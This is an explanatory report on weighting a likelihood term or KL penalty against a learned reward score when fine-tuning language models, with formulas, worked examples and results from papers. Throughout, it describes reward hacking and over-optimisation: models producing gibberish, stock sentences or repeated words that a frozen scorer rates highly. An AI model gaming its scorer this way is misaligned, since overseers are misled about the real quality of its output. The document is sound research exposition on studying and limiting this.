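# Balancing likelihood against a learned score when training a language model

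## The combined loss and the problem it addresses

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to any piece of text. Developers first train it to imitate a very large body of human writing. They often then train it for a quality that imitation does not guarantee, such as accuracy in summaries or helpfulness in answers. A common method is to have another trained model score each output and to adjust the language model to raise that score. Taken far enough, this training ruins the text. The training loss (the quantity that training reduces) therefore usually includes a second part that keeps the language model close to ordinary language, and the developer has to decide how much weight to give each part.

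### Likelihood and perplexity

Language models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt $x$ and the tokens so far, the model outputs a probability for every possible next token. The probability of a whole output $y$ of $n$ tokens is the product of these:

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The symbol $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable parameters. The letter $\pi$ comes from reinforcement learning, where researchers call the system being trained a policy.

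To train by imitation, a developer takes a text $y^*$ that a person wrote and lowers the model's negative log-likelihood on it, also known as the next-token loss:

$$L_{\text{NLL}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log \pi_\theta(y^*_t \mid x, y^*_{<t})$$

The loss is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. A token's loss is 0.69 nats if the model gave it probability 1/2, and 4.6 nats if the model gave it probability 1/100. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so a low perplexity means that the model predicts the text well. At a perplexity of 20, the model's uncertainty about the next token is on average that of a choice among 20 equally likely tokens.

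Text can be predictable without being good. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, an OpenAI paper on summarising Reddit posts, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) pointed out that the next-token loss does not distinguish serious errors, such as made-up facts, from harmless ones, such as choosing a different synonym. The loss also trains the model to imitate every human example in the training set, including careless ones.

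### Learned scorers

A scorer is a learned model that takes a text and returns a number, the proxy score. This number stands in for the quality people actually want, the true objective. For example, in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained a small sentiment classifier to tell positive Amazon reviews from negative ones, and used its log odds that a text is positive as the score. A learned translation metric is also a scorer. It takes a sentence and its translation and predicts the rating a human judge would give the translation.

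The kind that matters most for chatbots is the reward model, which learns from human comparisons. People look at two outputs for the same prompt and pick the better one, $y_w$, over the worse one, $y_l$. The reward model $r$ then trains on the loss

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Training makes the difference between two scores approximate the log odds that a person prefers the first text, so a lead of 1 point predicts a 73% preference and a lead of 2 points predicts 88%. Only differences enter the loss, which leaves the zero point arbitrary. Stiennon and colleagues shifted their scores so that human-written summaries averaged 0. Ziegler and colleagues rescaled theirs to mean 0 and variance 1 on the original language model's outputs.

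A learned scorer can be about as reliable as a single person on ordinary text. The larger reward model of Stiennon and colleagues matched human labelers' preferences on 66.5% of comparisons between news summaries, while the labelers agreed with one another on 66.9%. The model's comparison data had not included news summaries.

### The general loss

Put together, the two parts are

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{lik}}(\theta) \;-\; \lambda \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\, r(x, y) \,\big]$$

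The first part, $L_{\text{lik}}$, is the likelihood term, and the second is the score term. In the score term, $\mathcal{D}$ is a collection of prompts, $y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)$ is an output that the language model samples for the prompt $x$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over prompts and samples. The minus sign makes the loss fall as the score rises. The weight $\lambda$ sets how many nats of the likelihood term one unit of score is worth.

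The scorer $r$ is frozen: its parameters stay fixed while $\theta$ changes. This is partly for convenience, since human labels arrive slowly. Ziegler and colleagues also tried collecting labels continuously and retraining the reward model 19 times during a run. They found the system hard to debug and the labels hard to check, and recommended working in batches by training a scorer, freezing it, training the language model against it, then gathering new labels and repeating.

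The likelihood term comes in two forms. The first, reference-text likelihood, is the next-token loss above, computed on a fixed set of human or curated texts throughout score training. The model must keep predicting real writing well while its own outputs move toward higher scores. Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, trained a summariser this way, but their score was ROUGE, a word-overlap formula, whereas later work uses a learned scorer.

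The KL penalty needs no reference texts. It compares the model with a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually a frozen copy from just before score training, by means of the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

The penalty is zero when the trained model and the reference model give every text the same probability. It grows large when the trained model often produces text to which the reference model gives very low probability. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), typical implementations apply the penalty at each token but the score only once, at the end of the output.

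As of 2026, most implementations of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual name for training against a reward model, include a KL penalty, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). Some recent large training runs omit it, according to *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026). One of that paper's examples takes its reward from fixed rules, which have different weaknesses from a learned scorer. A KL penalty can also be combined with a likelihood term. OpenAI did this for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), adding likelihood on pretraining text because the KL-penalised models had become worse at public language benchmarks.

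### Three notations for one balance

Papers write the weight in different ways, but converting between them is simple because multiplying a whole loss by a positive constant does not change where its minimum is.

| Notation | What training minimises | Weight in this notation | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight λ | likelihood term − λ · score | λ | |
| Mixing share γ | (1 − γ) · likelihood term − γ · score | λ = γ/(1 − γ) | γ = 0.9984 gives λ = 624 (Paulus and colleagues) |
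| KL coefficient β | β · KL − score | λ = 1/β | β = 0.1 gives λ = 10; β = 0.03 gives λ ≈ 33 (Ziegler and colleagues) |

Two values of λ, such as 624 and 10, can be compared only if the scale of the scores is known. Paulus and colleagues used ROUGE, which runs from 0 to 1, and summed the likelihood loss over a whole summary, about 53 tokens on average. At λ = 624, a gain of 0.01 in ROUGE offsets about 6 nats across the summary. Ziegler and colleagues had scores with an initial standard deviation of 1, so at λ = 10 one standard deviation of score offsets 10 nats of divergence. For a single output, 10 nats means that the trained model produces it about 22,000 times as often as the reference model would.

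The meanings of the symbols also vary between sources. In the InstructGPT paper, γ multiplies the likelihood of pretraining text and is not a mixing share. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, λ multiplies the penalty, so it is the inverse of the λ in this report.

### The two extremes

At λ = 0 the score has no effect. Training with reference-text likelihood is then ordinary language modelling. With the KL penalty, the loss is lowest when the model stays identical to the reference model, so training changes nothing.

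At very large λ, the likelihood term hardly matters, and the model moves to whatever text the scorer rates highest. Ziegler and colleagues saw this when they trained a model on their sentiment score with no KL penalty, using passages from novels as prompts. For every prompt printed in the paper, the model returned the same string, which includes the words "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily". Its average score was about +8, which corresponds to a 99.97% chance, according to the classifier, that the text is positive. Adding an entropy bonus, which rewards varied output, produced somewhat more varied gibberish with the same average score.

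### Why a frozen scorer can be exploited

The sentiment classifier was adequate by ordinary standards, but it was trained on product reviews, which didn't determine how it should score a string like the one above. A scorer gives every string a score, and for strings far from its training data that score is partly arbitrary, too low for some and too high for others. Scores that are too low do little damage, because the language model just stops producing those strings. Scores that are too high are more harmful, because training for a high score leads the model to find those strings and produce them more often.

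The language model also has many chances to find errors in the reward model. In the human-feedback experiments of Ziegler and colleagues, the reward model learned from at most 60,000 labels, while the language model produced 2 million samples in training. Stiennon and colleagues wrote that their reward model was trained on a small amount of comparison data from a fairly narrow range of summaries, and they did not know in advance how far they could optimize against it before its ratings became useless.

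This is an example of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone puts pressure on it for control. The popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, applied the law to frozen learned scorers. They found that true quality first rises with the proxy score, then falls while the proxy score keeps climbing. This later stage is called over-optimisation. It differs from overfitting, where a model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. An over-optimised model earns higher scores on new prompts as well as old ones, but the score is a flawed measure of quality.

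Degeneration is a visible collapse of outputs into repetition, one stock answer for every prompt, or loss of meaning. Over-optimisation can happen without it, for instance when a chatbot drifts toward long, confident answers that score well but don't help users. Some cases fall in between, such as the samples Stiennon and colleagues printed from a summariser they had deliberately over-optimised, to a divergence of about 250 nats. For a post by a 28-year-old man who wants to learn gymnastics, the summary begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby". The misspelt "postponees" appears again in the summary of a post about an office computer. The summaries are terribly written, though the researchers noted that they still convey the rough gist of each post.

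The likelihood term addresses this problem indirectly, by keeping the outputs close to ordinary text, where the scorer's training data came from and where its ratings deserve some trust. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization* calls the KL penalty a "last-resort hedge" because it limits how far a flawed score can lead the model but does not correct the score.

### Fluency, proxy score and true quality

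Anyone who claims that a likelihood term works has to say which of three measurements improved: fluency, the proxy score, or true quality. Fluency is how natural the text is, and researchers often approximate it by perplexity under a separate language model. The proxy score is the rating the frozen scorer gives. True quality is how good people would judge the text to be after reading it carefully. Human raters are expensive, so controlled experiments often replace them with a gold scorer, a stronger model whose ratings count as the truth.

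Text can do well on one of the three and badly on another. The sentiment gibberish had a nearly perfect proxy score and no fluency. Ziegler and colleagues accidentally got the opposite result when a coding error reversed the sign of the score but left the pull toward natural language working. Their labelers had instructions to give sexually explicit continuations very low ratings, so overnight the model learned to write only those, in coherent English, even when the prompt was innocent.

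Likelihood is a poor guide to quality, even among reasonably fluent texts. When Stiennon and colleagues compared pairs of summaries from their trained model, people preferred the summary with the higher log-probability under the earlier, purely imitative model at most 50% of the time, no better than chance. The reward model picked the preferred summary 62% of the time. This still leaves a large gap between the reward model's score and true quality, so training can raise the score without improving the summaries.

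The gap has not closed with newer models. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model against a learned judge built on the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3, with a larger model, gpt-oss-120b, as the gold scorer. The experiment tried KL coefficients from 0.001 to 0.1 (λ from 1,000 down to 10), as well as no penalty. By the gold scorer's ratings, all the resulting models showed similar reward hacking, meaning that their outputs earned high scores from the learned judge without the quality to match.

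## How the score changes the model's weights

A training program lowers the combined loss using its gradient, which measures how fast the loss changes as each model parameter changes. Backpropagation computes the gradient by working backwards from the loss through every step of the calculation, and each step has to be smooth. The next-token loss on a reference text is smooth because the model's probabilities vary smoothly with its parameters. The score term is harder to handle this way because the scorer takes actual tokens, which the language model picks by a random draw.

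Suppose the model gives "good" a probability of 0.60 and "bad" a probability of 0.40, and the draw comes out as "good". If a small change to the parameters raises 0.60 to 0.601, the same draw still gives "good", so the score doesn't change. When a further change switches the result to "bad", the score jumps. The score's slope with respect to the parameters is zero nearly everywhere and undefined at the jumps, so backpropagation gives the language model no useful gradient.

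The average score over all possible outputs varies smoothly with the model's weights, because it is a sum of scores weighted by probabilities. But the sum has too many terms to compute. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about $10^{288}$ different outputs of 64 tokens. Practical methods therefore estimate the gradient of the average from a small number of outputs.

### Policy gradient

The usual method needs only a number from the scorer. Ronald Williams published it in 1992 under the name REINFORCE. It uses the identity $\nabla \pi = \pi \nabla \log \pi$ to turn the gradient of the average score into another average, which sampling can estimate:

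$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}[r(x,y)] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

The program samples an output, scores it, and raises its log-probability in proportion to the score. Backpropagation can handle the log-probability, because once the draw is over the output is a fixed text like any other. In practice the program averages over $k$ samples and subtracts a baseline $b$ from each score:

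$$\hat g = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \big(r(x,y_i) - b\big)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$$

A baseline $b$ that doesn't depend on the sample leaves the estimate correct on average, because the probabilities sum to 1 and so the mean of $\nabla \log \pi$ is zero. In *Back to Basics*, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) recommend a leave-one-out baseline, where $b$ for each sample is the mean score of the other samples for the same prompt.

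Here is one update with made-up numbers. The prompt is "The film was". To keep the arithmetic short, the model has only three possible continuations, each with its own adjustable logit (the raw number that a softmax function converts into a probability). The program draws two samples and uses each one's score as the baseline for the other.

| Continuation | Probability before | Score | Score minus baseline | Probability after |
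|---|---|---|---|---|
| "a joy to watch" | 20% | 2.0 | +1.5 | 22.0% |
| "about two hours long" | 50% | 0.5 | −1.5 | 47.4% |
| "too loud" | 30% | not sampled | | 30.6% |

The formula gives a gradient of +0.75 for the first logit, −0.75 for the second and 0 for the third. With a step size of 0.1, the first two logits each move by 0.075, which produces the last column. A reward model's zero point is arbitrary, so adding 100 to both scores changes nothing of substance, and with the baseline the update is identical. Without the baseline, the update would be about forty times as large and would push "too loud" down hard only because it wasn't drawn. Researchers who complain about the variance of policy gradients mean this kind of noise.

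The likelihood term is easy to add. If it is the likelihood of reference text, the program computes its gradient in the ordinary way and adds it to the score gradient. If it is a KL penalty, the program can subtract $\beta \log(\pi_\theta / \pi_{\text{ref}})$ from each sample's score before the update, as Ahmadian and colleagues explain. At β = 0.1, an output that the trained model produces twice as often as the reference model loses about 0.07 points.

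Stiennon and colleagues used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a more elaborate method related to REINFORCE. PPO limits how much one update can change the model and trains an additional network, the critic, to predict the score from a partial output. The critic reduces variance but introduces bias, because its predictions are sometimes wrong. Ahmadian and colleagues doubted that the lower variance was worth the bias for language models. When they varied the PPO setting that controls this trade-off, the version with no bias and the most variance reached the highest reward. A plain policy gradient also beat PPO's win rate by 3.2% to 20.3% across their models and datasets. They argue that this is because a pretrained model already puts most of its probability on a few tokens at each step, so the samples, and hence the updates, vary less than in other uses of reinforcement learning.

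The same concentration makes the method slow to find anything new. In *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019) simulated the choice of a single token from a vocabulary of 30,715, starting from a trained translation model's probabilities. The best token scored 2, the ten initially most likely tokens scored 1, and the rest scored 0. REINFORCE made the best token the most probable within 100,000 updates only if it had started as the second most probable. When a real translation system's first choice was wrong, the right token ranked fourth or lower about half the time.

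Choshen and colleagues also gave every token the same score, so that there was nothing to learn. A single update still made the distribution more peaked in most cases, and average entropy, a measure of how spread out the probabilities are, fell from 2.9 to 2.85. A good baseline would cancel a constant score, so this result is partly an argument for using one. It is also a reason to interpret perplexity carefully, since a more peaked model tends to produce more predictable text whether or not it learned anything from the scorer.

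### Minimum risk training

Machine translation researchers often used a different estimate. Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2015), in *Minimum Risk Training for Neural Machine Translation*, sample a set $S$ of candidate translations, add the human translation, remove duplicates, and then treat the set as if it contained every possible output. They rescale the model's probabilities to sum to 1 within the set and minimise the expected cost:

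$$Q(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)^\alpha}{\sum_{y' \in S} \pi_\theta(y' \mid x)^\alpha}, \qquad L = \sum_{y \in S} Q(y \mid x)\, \Delta(y)$$

The loss $\Delta$ can be any number assigned to a sentence. Shen and colleagues used the negative of BLEU, a formula that counts word sequences shared with the human translation, whereas *BLEURT Has Universal Translations* (2023) used automatic metrics, including a learned one. The exponent $\alpha$ controls how sharply $Q$ concentrates on the candidates to which the model already gives high probability. About 100 samples per sentence worked well, and more brought no significant gain.

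In the film example, if the two sampled continuations are the whole set, α = 1 and the cost is minus the score, then their probabilities of 20% and 50% are rescaled to $Q$ values of 29% and 71%. The expected score within the set is 0.93. The loss gradient moves each candidate's log-probability in proportion to $Q$ times the gap between its own score and 0.93. The rescaling therefore supplies a kind of baseline without further work. *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (2021) points out this similarity.

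But the method doesn't optimise exactly the expected score, because candidates compete only with each other within the set, while in the full model they compete with every possible text. Choshen and colleagues proved that minimum risk training can settle on parameters that aren't even a local maximum of the expected score. They also thought it might be faster, since comparing candidates, and setting α below 1, can help less likely candidates become more probable.

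### Soft tokens and the straight-through estimator

If the scorer is itself a neural network, it has a gradient with respect to its input, and both methods so far leave that gradient unused. To use it, the program has to replace the random draw with something smooth. Jang, Gu and Poole (2016), in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*, began with an exact way of sampling: add independent random noise $g_i$, from what statisticians call a Gumbel distribution, to each token's logit $\ell_i$, and pick the token with the largest total. They then replaced "pick the largest" with a softmax at temperature $\tau$:

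$$\tilde y_i = \frac{\exp\big((\ell_i + g_i)/\tau\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big((\ell_j + g_j)/\tau\big)}$$

The result is a soft token, a set of weights over the whole vocabulary. If three tokens have totals of 1.0, 0.5 and −0.5, a temperature of 1 gives them weights of 55%, 33% and 12%. At a temperature of 0.1, the first token's weight is 99.3%. A language model first converts each token into a vector, its embedding, so a program can feed in a soft token by averaging the embeddings with these weights. All the randomness now comes from the noise, and the score varies smoothly with the logits.

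*The Concrete Distribution* (2016), which introduced the same relaxation independently, describes its gradients as low-variance and unbiased for a smooth substitute objective, but biased for the original objective with discrete tokens. Lowering the temperature reduces the bias but raises the variance.

The straight-through estimator keeps real tokens in the forward calculation. *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation* (2013) credits the idea to a 2012 lecture by Geoffrey Hinton: run the hard, all-or-nothing step as usual, but during backpropagation treat it as though it had passed its input through unchanged. Combined with Gumbel-softmax, the scorer receives the single winning token, while the gradient flows back through the soft weights. In code, the input is

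$$y_{\text{STE}} = y_{\text{hard}} - \mathrm{sg}(\tilde y) + \tilde y$$

where $\mathrm{sg}$ marks a quantity that backpropagation must treat as constant. The two soft terms cancel in value, but only one of them carries a gradient.

Jang and colleagues tested these estimators on images of handwritten digits, where a network with categorical variables had to predict the lower half of each digit from the upper half. The final loss was 73.1 nats with a policy-gradient estimator, 59.0 with Gumbel-softmax and 59.7 with its straight-through version. Each variable had ten possible values, so the result is weak evidence about sequences of tokens from a vocabulary of tens of thousands.

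### GRADE

In *GRADE*, Nel (2026) used the method to train a language model to continue IMDB film reviews in a positive tone. Training adjusted only a small set of weights added to Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters. The scorer had the same architecture, with a sentiment classifier trained on 5,000 reviews, and was over 90% accurate on held-out reviews. Another 10,000 reviews provided the training prompts, and the 25,000 reviews in the IMDB test set provided the prompts for the final evaluation. Each method ran for 250 training steps on continuations of up to 64 tokens.

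The straight-through version averaged a test score of 0.763, against 0.510 for PPO and 0.617 for REINFORCE. Soft tokens alone reached only 0.590, and their gradients sometimes exploded. Nel also reports a gradient standard deviation of 0.003 for the straight-through version and 0.050 for REINFORCE. For soft tokens alone it was 68.44, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's proposition that a Gumbel-softmax gradient never varies more than a policy gradient. A gradient that is smaller overall also has a smaller spread, so comparing standard deviations doesn't measure how much useful signal each gradient carried.

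GRADE keeps a KL penalty, with β = 0.1 (λ = 10) for every method. Even so, the straight-through model drifted furthest from the reference model, to a divergence of about 10–12, while REINFORCE stayed near zero. Nel sees the drift as a benefit of stable gradients, which allow larger steps. But at β = 0.1 the penalty for a divergence of that size should be 1.0 to 1.2 points, which is more than the average score the model reached. It's hard to see why a program minimising the combined loss would have produced such a large divergence.

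The experiment doesn't show whether the reviews got better. Every score came from the classifier that the models were trained against, and the experiment didn't measure fluency or use a gold scorer. All the methods also used the same learning rate, so a REINFORCE model that barely changed may have needed a larger one. The comparison didn't include the leave-one-out version that did well for Ahmadian and colleagues. I take GRADE as evidence that the direct gradient raises a proxy score quickly, but not yet that it produces better text.

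### Variance and memory

| Method | What the scorer supplies | Gradient of the expected score | What memory must hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE with a baseline | one number per output | unbiased, noisy | language model, reference model, scorer |
| PPO | one number per output | some bias, less noise | the same three models and a critic |
| Minimum risk training | one number per candidate | biased | a set of candidates for each input |
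| Straight-through Gumbel-softmax | a gradient at every token | biased, low noise in GRADE | intermediate results from generation and scoring |

Backpropagating through generation takes a lot of memory because the program needs the intermediate results of every token's calculation. Nel saved memory by keeping only the 256 most likely tokens at each position and recomputing some results when needed. A run took about two hours on one processor, compared with one hour for REINFORCE and an hour and a half for PPO. The scorer must also be differentiable and, in GRADE, share the language model's vocabulary. These requirements rule out human ratings and most existing scorers built by others.

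### Following the scorer's gradient

Policy gradient uses only the scores, but it can still exploit a scorer's flaws, and it produced the sentiment gibberish that Ziegler and colleagues found. However, the model has to sample text that exploits a flaw before policy gradient can reinforce it. A gradient taken directly through the scorer gives, for each position in the text, the change of input that would raise the score fastest, including changes toward tokens that the model hardly ever samples. In image recognition, researchers use such gradients to construct adversarial examples, which are inputs that a classifier confidently gets wrong.

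In *Plug and Play Language Models*, Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019) steered GPT-2 with a small attribute classifier without changing the model's weights. Before choosing each token, they took 3 to 10 gradient steps on the model's stored activations to make the classifier more confident that the text had, say, a positive tone. They warned that, "left unchecked", this quickly produces "unrealistic adversarial or fooling examples" as the text moves into regions of low probability. They therefore added a KL term that pulled the steered predictions toward the original ones, then sampled from a blend of the two distributions.

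Soft tokens add a problem of their own because scorers aren't trained on them. The average of the embeddings of "good" and "bad", for example, isn't a word, so its score is partly accidental. In *Entropy Aware Reward Guidance for Diffusion Language Model Alignment*, Tejaswi, Rout and colleagues (2026) distinguish two errors. With soft input, the averaged embedding may lie far from any real token, which makes the score unreliable. With the straight-through estimator, the score is reliable, but the program computes the gradient at the hard token and applies it to the soft one. Both errors grow when the model is unsure which token comes next. Their method mixes the two inputs, giving the hard token more weight where uncertainty is high.

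Tejaswi and colleagues tested it on diffusion language models, which start with a fully masked text and fill in the tokens over several rounds. The scorer's gradient adjusted the token probabilities in each round, and a separate 72-billion-parameter judge rated the finished text. On one set of prompts at low temperature, the best of four unguided outputs scored 3.74, soft tokens 4.12, the straight-through estimator 4.19 and the mixture 4.22. Limited use of the gradient therefore improved the ratings from a model other than the scorer. With more than four gradient steps per round, however, the ratings collapsed, which the researchers attribute to over-optimisation.

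### When every output scores alike

The score term can also fail by doing almost nothing. In the film example, suppose both continuations had scored 0.5. Each score minus its baseline would be zero, and so would the update, even if a much better continuation existed. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved a general version of this for scores between −1 and 1:

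$$\big\|\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}[r(x,y)]\big\| \;\le\; 6\, L\, \gamma\, \sigma^{2/3}$$

Here $L$ is the output length, $\gamma$ measures how strongly the model's logits respond to its parameters, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the scores that the model's own outputs receive for the prompt $x$. If $\sigma$ falls by a factor of eight, the bound falls by a factor of four. The average score doesn't affect the bound. The spread $\sigma$ is separate from the variance of the gradient estimate, and drawing more samples doesn't help when $\sigma$ is small, because the true gradient is itself close to zero.

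Razin and colleagues found many such prompts in three of the seven datasets of a text-generation benchmark. One was NarrativeQA, which asks questions about a passage. The pretrained model often continued the passage instead of answering, so nearly all its outputs earned the same low score. PPO alone reached an average test score of 0.116, compared with 0.544 when it followed a first phase of imitation training on reference answers. Higher learning rates, higher sampling temperatures and an entropy bonus didn't solve the problem. To test whether poor sampling fully explained it, the researchers built small classification tasks in which they could compute the exact gradient. Score training still stalled on these tasks, while imitation succeeded quickly.

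For the combined loss, this means one value of λ has very different effects on different prompts. Where σ is tiny, the score term contributes almost no gradient. Reference-text likelihood can still move the model there, since its gradient doesn't depend on the spread of scores. A KL penalty can't do this at the start of training, because the model equals the reference model and the penalty's gradient is zero. A little imitation is often enough to get started. On NarrativeQA, a first phase with 1% of the labelled inputs and 40% of the usual steps led to 96% of the reward achieved with the full phase.

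The choice of scorer matters for the same reason. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, extended the theory to training with a KL penalty and tested it on Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model. They built a scorer that ranked every pair of outputs exactly as the gold scorer did but gave them nearly equal scores. Training with it raised the gold scorer's ratings more slowly than training with learned scorers that misranked about a third of the model's own output pairs. In a second experiment with public reward models, however, the one with the widest spread of scores produced the largest rise in proxy score, but it was inaccurate, and the gold scorer's ratings did not rise to match.

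## Likelihood on reference text

In the older form of the combined loss, the model keeps learning to predict human-written text while the score term also trains it. The likelihood term never includes the model's own outputs, so it doesn't measure whether they read well. It protects their quality only indirectly, because the same parameters produce both the predictions of human text and the model's own writing.

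### Translation and summarisation, 2016–2017

Google used this loss in 2016 to refine its neural translation system. Its engineers first trained the system by likelihood alone until it stopped improving. Likelihood training never shows the model a wrong translation, so it doesn't teach the model that some wrong translations are better than others. To teach this, they added a score called GLEU, which is similar to BLEU but suits single sentences. GLEU counts the sequences of one to four tokens that an output shares with the human translation, then divides that count by the total number of such sequences in the output or in the human translation, whichever is larger.

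The likelihood term had a weight of 0.017 and the score had a weight of 1, so λ was about 59. A gain of 0.01 in GLEU, which runs from 0 to 1, therefore offset a loss of about 0.6 nats in the log-likelihood of a whole sentence. Google kept the likelihood term to stabilise training.

From English to French, average BLEU rose from 38.95 to 39.92. From English to German, it fell from 24.67 to 24.60 on the test set, despite rising about 0.4 on the development set. Human raters compared French translations from two groups of eight combined models, one before score training and one after. The average rating went from 4.46 to 4.44 on a scale from 0 to 6, while human translations got 4.82. The raters judged only 500 sentences and the gain in BLEU was under one point, so they could have missed a small improvement. Still, Google left the score term out of the models it later tested on production data.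 The comparison had no model trained on the score alone, so we can't tell from it how much the likelihood term contributed.

Paulus and colleagues did include a score-only model when they trained their news summariser the following year. Their score was ROUGE-L, which measures the longest series of words that a summary shares, in order, with the human-written one. The mixed loss gave the score term 0.9984 of the total weight. The competing summaries of 100 CNN and Daily Mail articles were then shown side by side with each article. Five people rated each summary from 1 to 10 for readability and relevance, without knowing its source.

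| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood only | 38.30 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| Score only | 41.16 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Both | 39.87 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

The score-only model had the best ROUGE and by far the worst readability. Its summaries often ended in incomplete sentences. One, about the racing driver Jenson Button missing the start of a Grand Prix, opens with two good sentences and ends with "To lead 2,000 laps. . In. . . And. ." It had a ROUGE-1 of 50, against 44 for the summary from the mixed loss. At test time, the researchers blocked every model from using the same three-word sequence twice. The damage might have looked different without this rule, which would have hidden much of any tendency to repeat.

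The likelihood term fixed the grammar in the mixed model's summary of the same article, but not the facts. The summary consists of complete sentences, but one of them describes Button as somebody's team mate "in the 11 races in Bahrain", which is nonsense.

The readability came with a lower score than score-only training achieved. The mixed model kept 39% of the ROUGE-L gain that score-only training had achieved over likelihood alone on the CNN and Daily Mail articles, and 94% on New York Times articles. The human ratings cover only the CNN and Daily Mail articles, so it isn't clear whether the mixed model's New York Times summaries were also readable.

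### BLEURT and the hotel review

GLEU and ROUGE compare an output with a human text word by word, which is crude but prevents one stock sentence from scoring well on every input. This isn't guaranteed with a learned scorer such as BLEURT, a translation metric that is trained on human ratings and compares each translation with a human reference.

*BLEURT Has Universal Translations* used six automatic metrics, one at a time, to train translation models between English and German, Chinese and Finnish. Each model first trained on likelihood alone, then on the metric alone, by minimum risk training. The researchers measured all the metrics at the point where the one in training was highest. These were the changes when the metric was BLEURT:

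| Direction | BLEURT | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| English to German | +14.96% | −100% |
| English to Chinese | +28.97% | −96.77% |
| English to Finnish | +2.19% | −51.22% |
| German to English | +0.36% | −1.27% |
| Chinese to English | +1.65% | −7.05% |
| Finnish to English | +0.29% | −3.67% |

For German, a fall of 100% in BLEU means that the translations had practically nothing in common with the human ones. The model gave the same sentence about a hotel as its translation of 689 of the 3,003 test sentences. In English, that sentence begins roughly "Location of the hotel was basically excellent, hotel staff largely obliging", and it includes the non-word "hilfehilfsbereit", or "helphelpful". For another 386 test sentences, the model gave a version that differed by one capital letter, so the two versions made up 36% of its output.

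BLEURT scored the sentence highly whatever the reference was. It gave 0.87 against "123", 0.90 against the single letter "a", and 0.83 against "May the sunshine always be with you." The researchers call such a sentence a universal translation.

The translation model could easily produce hotel reviews because its parallel training texts contain a great many of them. The researchers suggest that BLEURT fails to penalize these sentences for a related reason, since its own training data come from translation corpora and include a large amount of synthetic text. If so, training on the reference text helped lead the model to this flaw in BLEURT, because it had already made hotel reviews probable and the score term only had to reinforce them.

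The result also depended on the direction of translation. Training on BLEURT did little harm to translation into English and improved its scores on three of the other learned metrics. Testing only on translation into English would not have revealed what happened in German and Chinese.

BARTScore failed in more translation directions than BLEURT did. It rates a translation by the probabilities that BART, a pretrained language model, assigns to the text. Training on it lowered BLEU by at least 98% in five of the six directions. From German to English, the most frequent outputs just repeated the word "Mallorca!". The researchers think the method itself is the cause, because a generation-based score tends to favour text that is easy to generate. When they tried a version that used only the probability of the human reference given the translation, the model learned suffixes that it could attach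 to a correct translation without lowering the score.

BARTScore is also a likelihood, but it is computed on the model's own output, so repetition can easily raise it. Repetition can't raise the likelihood of a fixed set of human texts in the same way, because the model doesn't choose those texts.

Training on the other learned metrics, COMET and UniTE, didn't cause a collapse. Both are also trained on human ratings, and training on either one raised the scores from both. From English to German, though, training on COMET lowered BLEU by 15%, and training on UniTE lowered it by 32% to 39%, depending on whether UniTE's input included the source sentence. The researchers interpret this as a shift toward translations that keep the meaning of the reference but use different words, though BLEU alone can't confirm that.

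### Repairing the collapse

The researchers tried two fixes on the English-to-German model. The first added next-token loss on the human translations. They split the total weight between the BLEURT term and the likelihood term, following the mixing notation of Paulus and colleagues. As the share of next-token loss grew, the fall in the other metrics gradually disappeared. The best results came with a BLEURT weight of 0.6 or 0.4, which makes λ 1.5 or 0.67. At those settings, BLEU and BERTScore, a metric that compares word embeddings, held steady, while the metrics trained on human ratings rose.

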